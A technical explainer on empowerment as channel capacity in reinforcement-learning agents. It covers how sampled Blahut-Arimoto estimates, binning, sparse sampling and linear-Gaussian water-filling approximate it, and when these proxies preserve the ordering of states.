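# Approximating empowerment in continuous state spaces, and when the approximations agree with the true channel capacity

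## What empowerment measures and what it means for a proxy to track it

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will later sense. The agent can be anything that acts and senses, such as a simulated animal, a robot or a program playing a game. Each state the agent can be in has its own empowerment, usually expressed in bits. The value is zero where all actions lead to the same sensed result, and it grows with the number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart. Formally, empowerment is the capacity of a communication channel from the agent's actions to the state it then senses.

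*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed empowerment as a utility function that needs no task. Its rule of thumb was that an agent with nothing particular to do should keep its options open, as Othello players do well to seek positions with many available moves. Researchers have since used empowerment mainly to motivate artificial agents that have no hand-written goal. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) applied it to standard control problems and to exploration. *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) multiplied a navigation reward by a related quantity to keep a simulated drone clear of obstacles, which raised the drone's success rate from 82% to as much as 99%. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that built houses in the survival game Crafter. Other work studies groups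 of agents, and some researchers treat empowerment as a measure of agency itself.

A computer can find the capacity to any precision in a small world with finitely many states and actions, but almost never for a robot whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Researchers instead compute a substitute, or proxy, such as an estimate from samples, the exact capacity of a simplified system, a volume, or a bound that a neural network learns. How good a proxy has to be depends on what its user needs it for.

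### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of a random quantity X is the uncertainty about its value before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A quantity with N equally likely values has log₂ N bits, the most that N values allow, and a quantity whose value is certain has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. The difference between the two is the mutual information,

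I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

which measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. It is zero when X and Y are independent, and it has the same value if X and Y change places.

A channel is a rule that gives the probability p(y|x) of each output y for each input x. The mutual information between input and output depends on this rule and also on how often the sender uses each input. The channel capacity removes the second dependence by taking the best case:

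C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

Capacity is therefore a property of the channel alone. Empowerment applies this definition to an agent in a state s. The input is the action A, the output is the next sensed state S′, and

C(s) = max over p(a|s) of I(A; S′ | s).

In the n-step version, the input is a sequence of n actions, where n is the horizon, and the output is the state the agent senses after the last action. The agent chooses the sequence in advance. If it could choose later actions based on what it observes along the way, the relevant capacity would instead be the feedback capacity.

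Because I(A;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A), a state scores highly when the agent can produce many different outcomes and predict which one each action will produce. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes these two parts as variety and controllability. Empowerment is zero when outcomes vary at random regardless of the action, just as it is when nothing ever happens.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give an example small enough to check by hand. An agent stands in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. It can go left, go right, or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Once the agent enters an arm, it is trapped and sees the same thing forever, whatever it does, so its empowerment there is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. At the start, left and right both give an even chance of cheese or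 shock, so they count as one option. The cue is the second option, so empowerment is 1 bit. After the agent visits the cue, all three actions have distinct, predictable results, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits.

The maximum in the definition matters even here. If an agent at the start chose among its three actions with equal probability, it would visit the cue only a third of the time, and the mutual information would be about 0.918 bits. To reach the full bit, it would have to visit the cue half the time.

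### Counting reachable states

If the world is discrete and noiseless, each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so H(S′|A) = 0 and the mutual information reduces to H(S′). This is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by selecting one action sequence for each state and choosing uniformly among them. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

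On an open grid where an agent can step in four directions or stay put, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. For five steps that is 61 cells, so empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. Walls make empowerment vary from cell to cell, and a map of these values is called an empowerment landscape. Klyubin and colleagues computed the values for a 10 by 10 maze. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the most confined places to 5.52 bits (46 cells) in the most open ones. The range was 1 to 2.32 bits for one step and 4.50 to 6.41 bits for ten. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all other cells, but this relation cannot hold in general because the world may be different just beyond the n-step horizon.

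A horizon can also be too long to be useful. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out that an agent with 100 steps could reach every cell of the maze from every other. Its empowerment would then be the same in every cell, at log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

Empowerment depends as much on what the agent senses as on what it can do. The open grid in the 2005 paper can also contain a box. If the agent can push the box and its sensor reports the box's position, five-step empowerment rises from 5.93 bits far from the box to 7.79 bits near it, because different routes to the same cell leave the box in different places. With the same physics but a sensor that reports only the agent's own position, the box has no effect and empowerment is the same everywhere. A richer sensor is not always better. In a standard software version of the T-maze, the agent observes its position, its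 reward and the cue together, which gives 24 combinations. Wilson and colleagues found that every action then has its own distinct set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the first step and no longer reflects the value of visiting the cue.

### Why continuous states are harder

The differential entropy h of a continuous quantity is defined like discrete entropy, but with an integral over the probability density in place of the sum. Unlike discrete entropy, it can be negative. A quantity spread evenly over an interval of length L has h = log₂ L, which is negative when L is less than 1 and falls without limit as the interval shrinks. Mutual information remains meaningful because it is a difference of two differential entropies, but it can be infinite for continuous quantities.

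Salge and colleagues show this with a channel that simply copies its input, so that s′ = a. If the agent draws its action uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, then h(S′) = 0. Once the action is known, the outcome is a single point, so h(S′|A) = −∞. The mutual information is therefore 0 − (−∞) = ∞, because a real number has infinitely many digits and a noiseless channel transmits all of them. Without noise, empowerment is infinite in any state where the agent has even slight continuous control, so a pinned robot that can move one finger by a millimetre has the same empowerment as a free one.

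With a finite set of actions, empowerment is finite but can still fail to distinguish between states. Jung and colleagues worked with N possible action sequences and continuous states. Without noise, different sequences almost always end in at least slightly different states, so empowerment equals log N nearly everywhere. To fix this, they added Gaussian noise with a small variance to the outcome, which can be interpreted as the limited resolution of the agent's sensors or actions.

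Observation noise alone is not enough if the actions have no limit. Scarlett (2023), in *CS3236 Lecture Notes #5*, gives the reason: a sender can space its inputs so far apart that the noise never confuses them, and send as many different messages as it likes. Information theorists therefore add a power constraint, a limit P on the average squared size of the input. For a single input with Gaussian noise of variance σ² the capacity is then

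C = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²),

which equals 1 bit when P is three times σ² and grows without bound as the noise vanishes or the limit on power disappears. This is one of few solved cases. Salge and colleagues knew of no formula for the capacity of a continuous channel in general. They also remark that the power constraint has its quadratic form because that makes the problem tractable, and that other limits would probably suit a real robot better.

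In a continuous world, a state's empowerment is defined only once someone has chosen the horizon, the observation noise, the limits on action and the sensor. Daubt and Redder set the horizon to the time their vehicle needs to stop from full speed, arguing that a much longer horizon makes every trajectory end in a collision and a much shorter one reveals little. Ji, Lin and colleagues counted only the agent's inventory in Crafter as the sensed state. If they had included health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to lower its own health at will.

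The noise level can change which of two states has more empowerment. Suppose that from state s the agent can reach any point of a thin strip, 8 units long and 0.1 wide, and from state t any point of a square with sides of 1. As a rough stand-in for noise, divide the plane into square cells and let the agent tell two outcomes apart only if they fall in different cells. With cells of side 0.05, the strip contains 320 distinguishable outcomes and the square 400, so t has more empowerment. With cells of side 0.5, the strip contains 16 and the square 4, so s has more. Both results are correct, but they measure different quantities, so a comparison between a proxy and a reference value means little unless both use the same settings.

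### The source distribution is not the control policy

The maximum in the definition ranges over distributions of imagined action sequences, called source distributions or, in some papers, probing policies. The rule by which the agent actually acts is its control policy. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) suggests picturing an agent without its controller and asking what the remaining body could do. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) makes the same separation. It uses the source distribution to compute the value of a state, and a planning algorithm then uses those values to produce the control policy.

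A policy that seeks empowerment and the action sequences that achieve the channel capacity can move an agent in opposite directions. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a mountain with many trails. A policy that seeks empowerment climbs to the peak, where all the trails are open, and stays there. The action sequences that carry the most information from the peak go down, each by a different trail. The paper calls the capacity "potential" empowerment and the information that a given set of behaviours actually transmits "effective" empowerment. Effective empowerment can be zero even when potential empowerment is not. In the T-maze, an agent that always wants the cheese visits the cue and then takes the cheese every time, so its choices carry no information, although its potential empowerment after the cue is 1.585 bits.

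The mutual information is at most C(s) for any source distribution. A method that measures the information in an agent's existing behaviour therefore gives a lower bound on empowerment, and the gap between the two may differ between states. In the T-maze, when all actions are equally likely, the gap is about 0.08 bits at the start and zero in the other states.

At least one recent method merges the two distributions. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, observe that standard controllers centre the source distribution on doing nothing and derive the executed action separately from the slope of the empowerment landscape. Their method instead uses one distribution for both purposes, centred on the action plan the agent is about to carry out. The resulting quantity depends on the plan as well as the state, and it reduces to standard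 empowerment when the plan is to do nothing.

### Five levels of agreement

How closely a proxy Ĉ must track the capacity C depends on how empowerment is used. The following table lists five levels of agreement.

| Level | Condition | Sufficient for |
|---|---|---|
| Same values | Ĉ(s) = C(s) in every state | any use, including statements in bits |
| Same order of states | Ĉ(s) > Ĉ(t) exactly when C(s) > C(t) | choosing the best of several known next states |
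| Same best state | Ĉ and C have their maximum at the same state | picking a target |
| Same gradient direction | the slopes of Ĉ and C point the same way in every state | climbing the landscape in small steps |
| Same order of policies | Ĉ and C rank control policies alike | training a policy with the proxy as its reward |

"Rank agreement" usually means that the proxy and the true channel capacity C put states in the same order, but it can also apply to policies. Ranking policies requires a score for each one. A common choice is the expected sum of γᵗC(sₜ) over the states the policy visits, where t is the time step and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

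If the proxy equals the capacity at every state, the two also agree at every other level. If they rank states in the same order, they have the same best state. If the proxy is also a smooth function of the capacity with a positive slope, such as 2C or C + 5, the gradient directions agree as well. Most other implications fail. Suppose the capacity along a line of states has two peaks, one of 5 bits and the other of 4, and the proxy stretches the lower peak to 6 without shifting the location of that peak or the valley. The proxy slopes the same way as the capacity at every point, so following it uphill leads to the same peak, but its best state is wrong. The right order of states also doesn't ensure the right order of policies, because a policy's score adds up values from many states and therefore depends on the sizes of the differences between them.

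Identifying the exact state with the highest empowerment can also matter less than one would expect. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues computed ten-step empowerment for a pole hinged to a cart, with the pole's angle as the only sensed variable, divided into 101 bins. Some states in which the pole leaned to one side while swinging back towards the vertical scored 0.07 bits higher than the upright, motionless state. But the agent could not reach those states by its own actions, and a controller that greedily picked the better of its two available pushes at each moment balanced the pole upright. A proxy that missed the leaning states and put the maximum at the vertical would have identified the wrong best state but might well have produced the same behaviour.

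### What a bound on the error guarantees

Exact agreement is rare, so it helps to know how much order survives a given error. Suppose that the proxy is within d of the truth in every state, so that |Ĉ(s) − C(s)| ≤ d. Then it orders correctly any two states whose true values differ by more than 2d. To see this, let C(s) > C(t) + 2d. The proxy can be too low at s by at most d and too high at t by at most d, so

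Ĉ(s) ≥ C(s) − d > C(t) + d ≥ Ĉ(t).

The same argument also works from proxy values to true values, which is more useful in practice because a user sees only the proxy values. If two proxy values differ by more than 2d, the true values have the same order. The true value of the state with the highest proxy value is at most 2d below the true maximum. These bounds cannot be improved without knowing more about the errors, because if two states' true values differ by less than 2d, an error of d downwards at the better state and d upwards at the other reverses their order.

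How accurate the proxy must be depends on how much empowerment varies across states. Five-step empowerment in the maze spans 2.06 bits, so an error bound of d = 0.1 bits guarantees the correct order for many pairs of cells, but a bound of 1.03 bits or more guarantees it for none. Around a box that the agent cannot move, empowerment spans only 0.07 bits, from 5.86 to 5.93. The leaning pole's empowerment also exceeds the upright pole's by 0.07 bits, and in both cases the guarantee requires a proxy accurate to better than 0.035 bits.

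An error that is the same in every state does not change the order of the states, because it cancels in any comparison between two of them. Daubt and Redder rely on this. When the noise is small and does not depend on the state, the capacity is roughly the largest possible differential entropy of the outcome minus the entropy of the noise. They drop the second term because it is constant. The guarantee can therefore be sharpened by replacing the size of the error with its spread, meaning its largest value minus its smallest. For example, a lower bound that falls short of the capacity by between 3.0 and 3.2 bits in every state is a poor estimate of the capacity, but it correctly orders any two states whose capacities differ by more than 0.2 bits.

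A small error in a proxy's values does not guarantee a small error in its gradient. Suppose the state is a single number x and the proxy is Ĉ(x) = C(x) + d sin(kx). The proxy is always within d of the true value, but its slope can be wrong by as much as dk, and k can be arbitrarily large. Small ripples do occur in computed landscapes. The curve for the pole does not rise quite steadily as the starting angle approaches the vertical, which Klyubin and colleagues attribute partly to sampling error and partly, probably, to branching points in the dynamics. A controller that follows the local slope can go the wrong way on such a ripple, even when the proxy's values are almost perfect.

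## Sampling outcomes and iterating to the capacity

For a finite set of action sequences with known outcome probabilities, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm is the usual way to compute the capacity to any desired precision. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published it independently in 1972. Jung and colleagues extended it to continuous states, and their version approximates the capacity more closely than most faster methods.

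### The algorithm by hand

The algorithm adjusts the source distribution p(a) until no further adjustment raises the mutual information. At each round it compares the outcomes of every action sequence a with the average outcome distribution q(s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a). The comparison uses the divergence

d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / q(s′)],

where the sum runs over the outcomes s′. It is zero if a produces the same outcomes as the average and grows as they stand out. The mutual information is the average of d(a), weighted by p(a). The steps are:

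1. Give each of the N sequences the probability 1/N.
2. Compute q and every d(a).
3. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then divide by the total so that the probabilities again sum to 1.
4. Return to step 2.

Jung and colleagues give a small world that suits a hand calculation. It has three states and two actions, A and D. In state 1, action A stays put with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state 2, while D leads to state 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to state 3. In state 2, A stays and D leads to state 3, which is a trap. An agent that starts in state 1 and acts twice has four sequences:

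| Sequence | Ends in state 1 | Ends in state 2 | Ends in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 |
| AD | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| DA | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With equal probabilities, the average outcome is (0.2025, 0.4275, 0.37). The divergence of AA is 0.81 log₂(0.81/0.2025) + 0.19 log₂(0.19/0.4275) = 1.398 bits. For AD, DA and DD it is 0.429, 0.546 and 1.434 bits. The multipliers in step 3 are therefore 2.63, 1.35, 1.46 and 2.70, and AA and DD gain weight at the expense of the other two. The next rounds go the same way:

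| Rounds | p(AA) | p(AD) | p(DA) | p(DD) | Mutual information | Largest d(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.952 | 1.434 |
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.165 | 0.179 | 0.332 | 1.062 | 1.272 |
| 2 | 0.345 | 0.125 | 0.151 | 0.379 | 1.089 | 1.170 |
| 3 | 0.357 | 0.102 | 0.141 | 0.400 | 1.097 | 1.130 |
| Limit | 0.361 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.416 | 1.118 | 1.118 |

AD ends with no weight because its outcomes are exactly those of an agent that picks DA nine times out of ten and DD otherwise.

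The last two columns bracket the capacity in every round:

Σ p(a) d(a) ≤ C ≤ max d(a).

The lower bound follows from the definition of capacity. For the upper bound, let p* be the best source distribution and q* its average outcome distribution. The capacity is the average divergence from q*, weighted by p*. Measuring the divergences from the current q instead adds the divergence of q* from q to this average. That term is never negative, so the new average is at least the capacity. The largest divergence from q is at least as large as this average, so it is an upper bound on the capacity. The error cannot exceed the gap between the two bounds, so a user can stop iterating once the gap is small enough.

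Jung and colleagues used a weaker rule, stopping when the estimate changed by less than a threshold from one round to the next. In the table, the third round changes the estimate by only 0.008 bits but leaves it 0.021 bits too low. If the calculations are exact, the estimate after k rounds from a uniform start is at most log₂ N / k bits below the capacity. For N = 125 sequences and k = 150 rounds, this is 0.046 bits.

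Skipping the iteration and keeping the uniform probabilities can underestimate the capacity. In an example from a talk by Jung, 100 of 101 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. Uniform probabilities yield about 0.08 bits, whereas the capacity is 1 bit, which the agent attains by choosing the last action half the time. Uniform probabilities can also distort comparisons between states. In the three-state world at five steps, the capacities of states 1 and 2 are almost equal, at 1.01 and 1 bit, but uniform probabilities give 0.46 and 0.19 bits, because most of the 32 sequences from state 2 end in the trap.

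### From sums to samples

In a continuous state space the sum over outcomes becomes an integral, which Jung and colleagues replaced with an average over random samples. They first listed every combination of a few discrete actions over n steps. For each combination, a model supplied a Gaussian distribution of the final state. The computer drew M = 200 samples from each Gaussian, evaluated the density of every sample under all N Gaussians, and estimated the divergences as

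d(a) ≈ (1/M) Σ log₂ [p(s′ⱼ|a) / Σ p(b) p(s′ⱼ|b)].

Here the outer sum runs over the M samples s′ⱼ drawn for sequence a, and the inner sum runs over all sequences b. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. The samples stay the same in every round, so the computer has to evaluate the densities only once per state. The limit was 150 rounds, and the stopping threshold was 10⁻⁵.

They tested the method on three simulated machines whose equations of motion the agent knew. At each moment the agent predicted the state each available action would lead to, computed the empowerment of each state, and took the action that led to the highest empowerment.

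| Task | Actions | Steps | Sequences | log₂ N | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | 3 | 125 | 6.97 bits | 0.01 |
| Bicycle | 5 | 3 | 125 | 6.97 bits | 0.001 |
| Acrobot | 3 | 5 | 243 | 7.92 bits | 0.01 |

The pendulum's motor was too weak to lift the pole directly, so the controller had to swing the pole back and forth to gather energy. The empowerment controller did this and then balanced it upright for the rest of the 20-second run. Its path was close to that of a controller optimised by dynamic programming to reach the top as fast as possible. Plots in Jung's talk show that the empowerment landscape, computed on a 100 by 100 grid, has the same overall shape as the optimal controller's value function. These similarities are encouraging for control but provide little evidence that the empowerment values are accurate, since the value function measures something else.

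The bicycle moved at constant speed and fell over if it leaned more than 12 degrees, after which its empowerment was zero. The agent could shift the rider's weight or turn the handlebar. It kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of initial leans and roll rates, and no controller could have prevented many of the failures.

The acrobot is a two-link arm that hangs from a bar like a gymnast, with a motor only at the hips. The agent swung it up into a handstand and held it there. This result needs more caution because the researchers took one of the three actions, "balance", from a controller designed for the handstand. Far from the handstand, that action saturates and becomes identical to one of the other two, leaving at most 2⁵ = 32 different sequences and a ceiling of 5 bits. Near the handstand, all 3⁵ = 243 sequences can differ. The recorded empowerment rose during the swing-up,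 within a range of about 2.9 to 5 bits, and peaked in the handstand. Some of that rise may reflect the extra action rather than the arm's mechanics.

### When the agent must learn the dynamics

Jung and colleagues also dropped the assumption that the agent knows the equations of motion. They used Gaussian-process regression, which fits smooth functions to data and returns a Gaussian prediction with a larger variance where data are scarce. They fitted a separate model for each combination of state coordinate and action to predict the change in that coordinate, so the pendulum needed ten models. To look several steps ahead, they fed the mean of each prediction into the next and ignored its variance.

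The shortcut understates the final variance, as they note, and outcomes that look too sharp make empowerment look too high. They considered the error negligible over three to five steps. Scarce data have the opposite effect. The algorithm treats the model's ignorance as noise in the channel, so an unexplored region can appear to offer little control. To make the agent explore anyway, the researchers moved the score of an uncertain action towards log N, the largest possible value:

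score = c + u (log N − c),

where c is the computed empowerment and u runs from 0 for the most certain predictions to 1 for the least.

On the pendulum, this agent settled into steady behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard algorithm that learns a model while maximising a reward, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space. RMAX ended with the better score on the swing-up task, about 56 against 78 (lower is better). Empowerment alone does not explain the difference in speed, because RMAX used a grid that does not generalise between cells and also had to learn where the goal was. The finding more relevant to the accuracy of the estimates is that a model learned from a few hundred transitions was good enough to swing the pendulum up.

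### Sorting outcomes into bins

The Gaussian assumption can fail, for instance when a small push determines whether a robot hits an obstacle or misses it. An alternative is to divide the state space into bins, simulate each action sequence many times and count how often the result falls in each bin. The ordinary discrete algorithm then applies, with no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

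Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, computed one-step empowerment for a pendulum by binning its angle and speed. They always used 36 bins of 10 degrees each for the angle and varied the number of speed bins. With no speed bins, the empowerment landscape was a simple wave. With two, one for each direction of motion, it gained some structure, and with 20 it resembled the landscape from the Gaussian method. They took this resemblance as a sign that the Gaussian method was the most accurate. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a visual comparison of two approximations, and both would share any error caused by the discrete actions.

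Coarse bins can make the estimated capacity too high or too low. If the bin probabilities are exact, binning can only lower the capacity, because it discards information. The loss is uneven, because two angles 1 degree apart count as different if a boundary lies between them, whereas two angles 9 degrees apart can count as the same. Moving all the boundaries by half a bin would change the empowerment landscape even though the pendulum stayed the same.

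The capacity estimate is too high when the bins are fine and there are too few samples. Suppose two actions have the same outcome distribution, spread evenly over 36 × 20 = 720 bins, so that the true capacity is zero. With 200 samples per action, most occupied bins contain samples from only one action. The two distributions therefore appear to differ, and the estimated mutual information is about 0.76 bits.

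Bins are not always an approximation, because the agent's real sensor may report only a coarse reading. In that case, Salge and colleagues point out, a calculation with matching bins may be closer to the true empowerment than one with continuous outcomes. For example, the landscape without speed bins describes an agent that senses its angle but not its speed.

### The ceiling at log N

A channel with N inputs cannot carry more than log₂ N bits. This limit applies to the true capacity if the agent has only N action sequences available. When the N sequences are sampled from a continuous range of actions, the computed value is a lower bound on the true capacity, and the gap between them depends on the state.

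Suppose an agent has a single continuous action that moves it along a line, and its observation noise has standard deviation σ. It can reach any point on a stretch 40σ long from state s, and any point on a stretch 400σ long from state t. If it can choose any action in the range, the capacities are roughly 3.3 and 6.6 bits. If it is limited to five evenly spaced actions, neighbouring outcomes are 10σ apart in s and 100σ apart in t, so the agent can tell all five apart in both states. Both states then receive log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, even though their capacities over the full range differ by more than 3 bits.

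The order can even reverse. Suppose a hard stop in t gives the two strongest actions the same result, while the reachable stretch is still 400σ long. Four distinct outcomes remain, so the estimate for t is 2 bits, below that for s, although the true capacity of t is still about twice that of s.

More noise removes such ties by making outcomes overlap, but too much hides the effects of different actions. Jung and colleagues chose the noise, the horizon and the step length by trial and error for each task. For the pendulum, they used a variance of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (almost 6 degrees) in the angle and 0.1 radians per second in the speed. The mechanics don't determine these numbers, and a different choice could change how the states rank by empowerment.

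### Too many sequences

With k actions per step, there are kⁿ sequences of n steps. Each round of the sampled algorithm compares every sequence with every other, so the computation grows as k²ⁿ. With five actions, three steps require about 3 million density evaluations per state, and five steps require about 2 billion. Salge and colleagues reported in 2012 that computing a full pendulum landscape for more than two steps took days.

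Faster computers have not removed the problem. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, computed empowerment in a 5 by 5 grid world with food in two opposite corners. They listed all 3,125 five-step action sequences and ran Blahut-Arimoto separately for each state, usually for about 50 iterations. The agent stayed near one food source, partly because the other was beyond its horizon. A ten-step horizon would have included both, but they did not try it because almost 10 million sequences would have required too much computation.

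One solution is to try only some of the action sequences. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) did this in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, using a deterministic world of blocks, where empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Their agent had 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, which makes about 10¹⁶ sequences. They tried 1,000 random sequences and counted the different places where the agent ended up.

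The count can only be too low. If a random sequence ends in state s′ with probability p(s′), then m independent tries find, on average,

R − Σ (1 − p(s′))ᵐ

of the R reachable states. States that few sequences reach are easy to miss, so the error depends on how unevenly the sequences are spread. The researchers tested several distributions over ten reachable states, all with a true empowerment of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. In one, a single state has probability 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each. In another, the probabilities halve from one state to the next, starting at 1/2. By the formula, 50 tries find on average 4.6 states in the first case and 6.0 in the second, and 500 tries find 9.9 and 9.1. Which of these two equally empowered situations looks better depends on the number of tries.

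In one experiment, the estimated number of reachable places after each possible action lay between 55 and 65, so chance could change the ranking of the actions. Salge and colleagues found this randomness useful because it helped the agent out of dead ends and led it to different defences against spreading lava, such as a dam in one run and tunnels in another. The estimate also favours places that the agent can reach by many routes, and access to these is harder to lose. These properties make sparse sampling useful for generating behaviour but a poor measure of empowerment. In a continuous world without noise or bins, nearly every state would score log₂ m, so the estimate could not be used to compare them.

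### What a reference value needs

The sampled Gaussian method has random error too. If the logarithms it averages have a standard deviation of 1 bit, the divergence estimated for one sequence from 200 samples has a standard error of 0.07 bits. Averaging over ten equally weighted sequences reduces this to about 0.02 bits. Such errors affected the controller's behaviour. When the bicycle started upright with a roll rate of 20 degrees per second, the controller saved it when it was rolling to one side but not to the other. When Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with more samples, the controller succeeded on both sides.

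A reference value should therefore come with error bars, which can be computed from the two bounds on the capacity. Once the iteration has fixed the source distribution, fresh samples give an unbiased estimate of its mutual information, which is on average a lower bound on the capacity. The largest divergence estimated from these samples is on average an upper bound, although sampling error loosens it. Repeating the draw shows how much both estimates vary. The old samples are less suitable because the algorithm has already used them to choose the probabilities.

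The bounds apply only to the chosen set of actions. To find out how much capacity that set misses, one can add new actions between the existing ones, which cannot lower the capacity, and repeat until the capacity stops rising. For the three-step pendulum, going from 5 torques to 9 and then 17 increases the number of sequences from 125 to 729 and then 4,913. Each round then takes 34 and about 1,500 times as much computation as the first. That is a lot for a whole landscape but feasible for a few dozen states, which is enough to test whether a proxy ranks them correctly. Where the outcomes come from a learned or Gaussian model, simulating the same states directly can show whether the model's distribution has the right spread and shape.

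In 2012, Salge and colleagues used the sampled pendulum landscape to judge a faster, linearised method, but the two methods' settings don't match. The sampled method limits each torque to a fixed range, whereas the linearised one limits the average squared size of the actions. Blahut-Arimoto can also impose the second kind of limit if step 3 includes an extra factor that reduces the weight of large actions.

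## Treating the dynamics as a linear channel with Gaussian noise

The sampled method is slow because it compares every action sequence with every other. Salge and colleagues (2012) avoided this by replacing the dynamics around each state with linear ones, for which the capacity has a formula. The actions stay continuous, so the estimate is not capped at log N, and the calculation for each state requires only one small matrix. The result is exact for the linear approximation, but not necessarily for the original dynamics.

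### From one matrix to separate channels

Let A be the whole action sequence, written as a column of numbers. If the actions are small, the final state changes roughly in proportion to them:

S′ ≈ K(s) + G(s)A + Z.

K(s) is the state the agent reaches if it does nothing. It shifts all outcomes equally, so it carries no information. G(s) is the gain matrix, and each of its entries is the derivative of one coordinate of the final state with respect to one action, taken at zero action. Z is Gaussian observation noise.

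The coordinates may have different units and different amounts of noise. Dividing each coordinate, and the matching row of G, by the standard deviation of its noise puts them on a common scale. If the noise is correlated across coordinates, a rotation first makes it independent. These steps are reversible, so they don't change the mutual information. Afterwards the noise has variance 1 in every direction, and G expresses the effects of actions in standard deviations of the noise.

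Any matrix is a rotation, followed by a stretch along perpendicular axes, followed by another rotation. The stretch factors are its singular values, g₁ ≥ g₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. G turns the unit ball of action sequences into an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths g₁, g₂ and so on. G has at most as many non-zero singular values as the state has coordinates, so a pendulum, whose state is its angle and speed, has at most two, however long the horizon.

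The rotations change neither the power of the actions nor the noise. What remains is a set of parallel channels, each of which multiplies its own input by gᵢ and adds noise of variance 1. An input of power Pᵢ produces a signal of variance gᵢ²Pᵢ, so the formula for a single Gaussian channel gives

C(s) = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ²Pᵢ), where Σ Pᵢ = P.

This approximation is exact for a truly linear system. Salge and colleagues rely on a proof from Telatar's *Capacity of Multi-antenna Gaussian Channels*, which treats radio links, where transmitted signals take the place of actions. The entropy of the noise is constant, so finding the capacity means maximising the entropy of the outcome. For a given covariance, a Gaussian outcome has the highest entropy, so the best source distribution is Gaussian. The inputs to the parallel channels should also be independent, because correlations between them can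 only lower the entropy of the outcome.

### Water-filling

The remaining task is to divide the power. A little extra power in channel i raises the capacity at the rate

1 / [2 ln 2 · (Pᵢ + 1/gᵢ²)],

which falls as Pᵢ grows. If this rate differed between two channels in use, moving power from the lower rate to the higher would increase the total. At the optimum, Pᵢ + 1/gᵢ² therefore has the same value w in every channel that receives power, and a channel with 1/gᵢ² above w receives none.

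The name water-filling comes from picturing a vessel with an uneven floor, at height 1/gᵢ² in channel i. If one pours in an amount P of water, the surface settles at height w, and the depth in each channel is its share of the power. With the k strongest channels under water,

w = (P + 1/g₁² + … + 1/gₖ²) / k,

and the right k is the largest one for which w exceeds 1/gₖ². Since 1 + gᵢ²Pᵢ = gᵢ²w in these channels, the capacity becomes

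C = (k/2) log₂ w + log₂(g₁g₂…gₖ).

### Two states that change places

Suppose that state A has singular values 3 and 0.5, while state B has 2 and 2. In A the floor is at 1/9 in the first channel and at 4 in the second. The first channel therefore takes all the power until P reaches 4 − 1/9, about 3.89, and up to that point

C(A) = ½ log₂(1 + 9P).

In B the channels are equal and share the power from the start, so

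C(B) = 2 · ½ log₂(1 + 4P/2) = log₂(1 + 2P).

The capacities are equal when 1 + 9P = (1 + 2P)², which simplifies to 5P = 4P². Apart from P = 0, the solution is P = 1.25, where both states have 1.81 bits. Below this power A has more empowerment, and above it B does:

| P | C(A), bits | C(B), bits | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.26 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.00 | A |
| 1 | 1.66 | 1.58 | A |
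| 1.25 | 1.81 | 1.81 | equal |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.32 | B |
| 10 | 3.40 | 4.39 | B |
| 100 | 6.29 | 7.65 | B |

Capacity grows only logarithmically with signal strength, so each increase in power adds less capacity than the last. A weak agent gains most by putting all its power into its most effective way of influencing the world, but a strong agent gains more by using a second, independent way than by putting more power into the first.

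Two simple proxies correspond to the two extremes. At low power the strongest channel matters most, and the capacity is approximately

C ≈ g₁²P / (2 ln 2),

so the largest singular value decides the order. At high power all k channels are in use and w approaches P/k, which gives

C ≈ (k/2) log₂(P/k) + log₂(g₁g₂…gₖ).

The first term is the same for all states with equal k, so the product of the singular values determines how these states rank. For a square matrix, this product is the absolute value of the determinant, and in general it is the square root of the determinant of GGᵀ. *MIMO I*, a textbook chapter on wireless communication, derives the same limits for radio channels.

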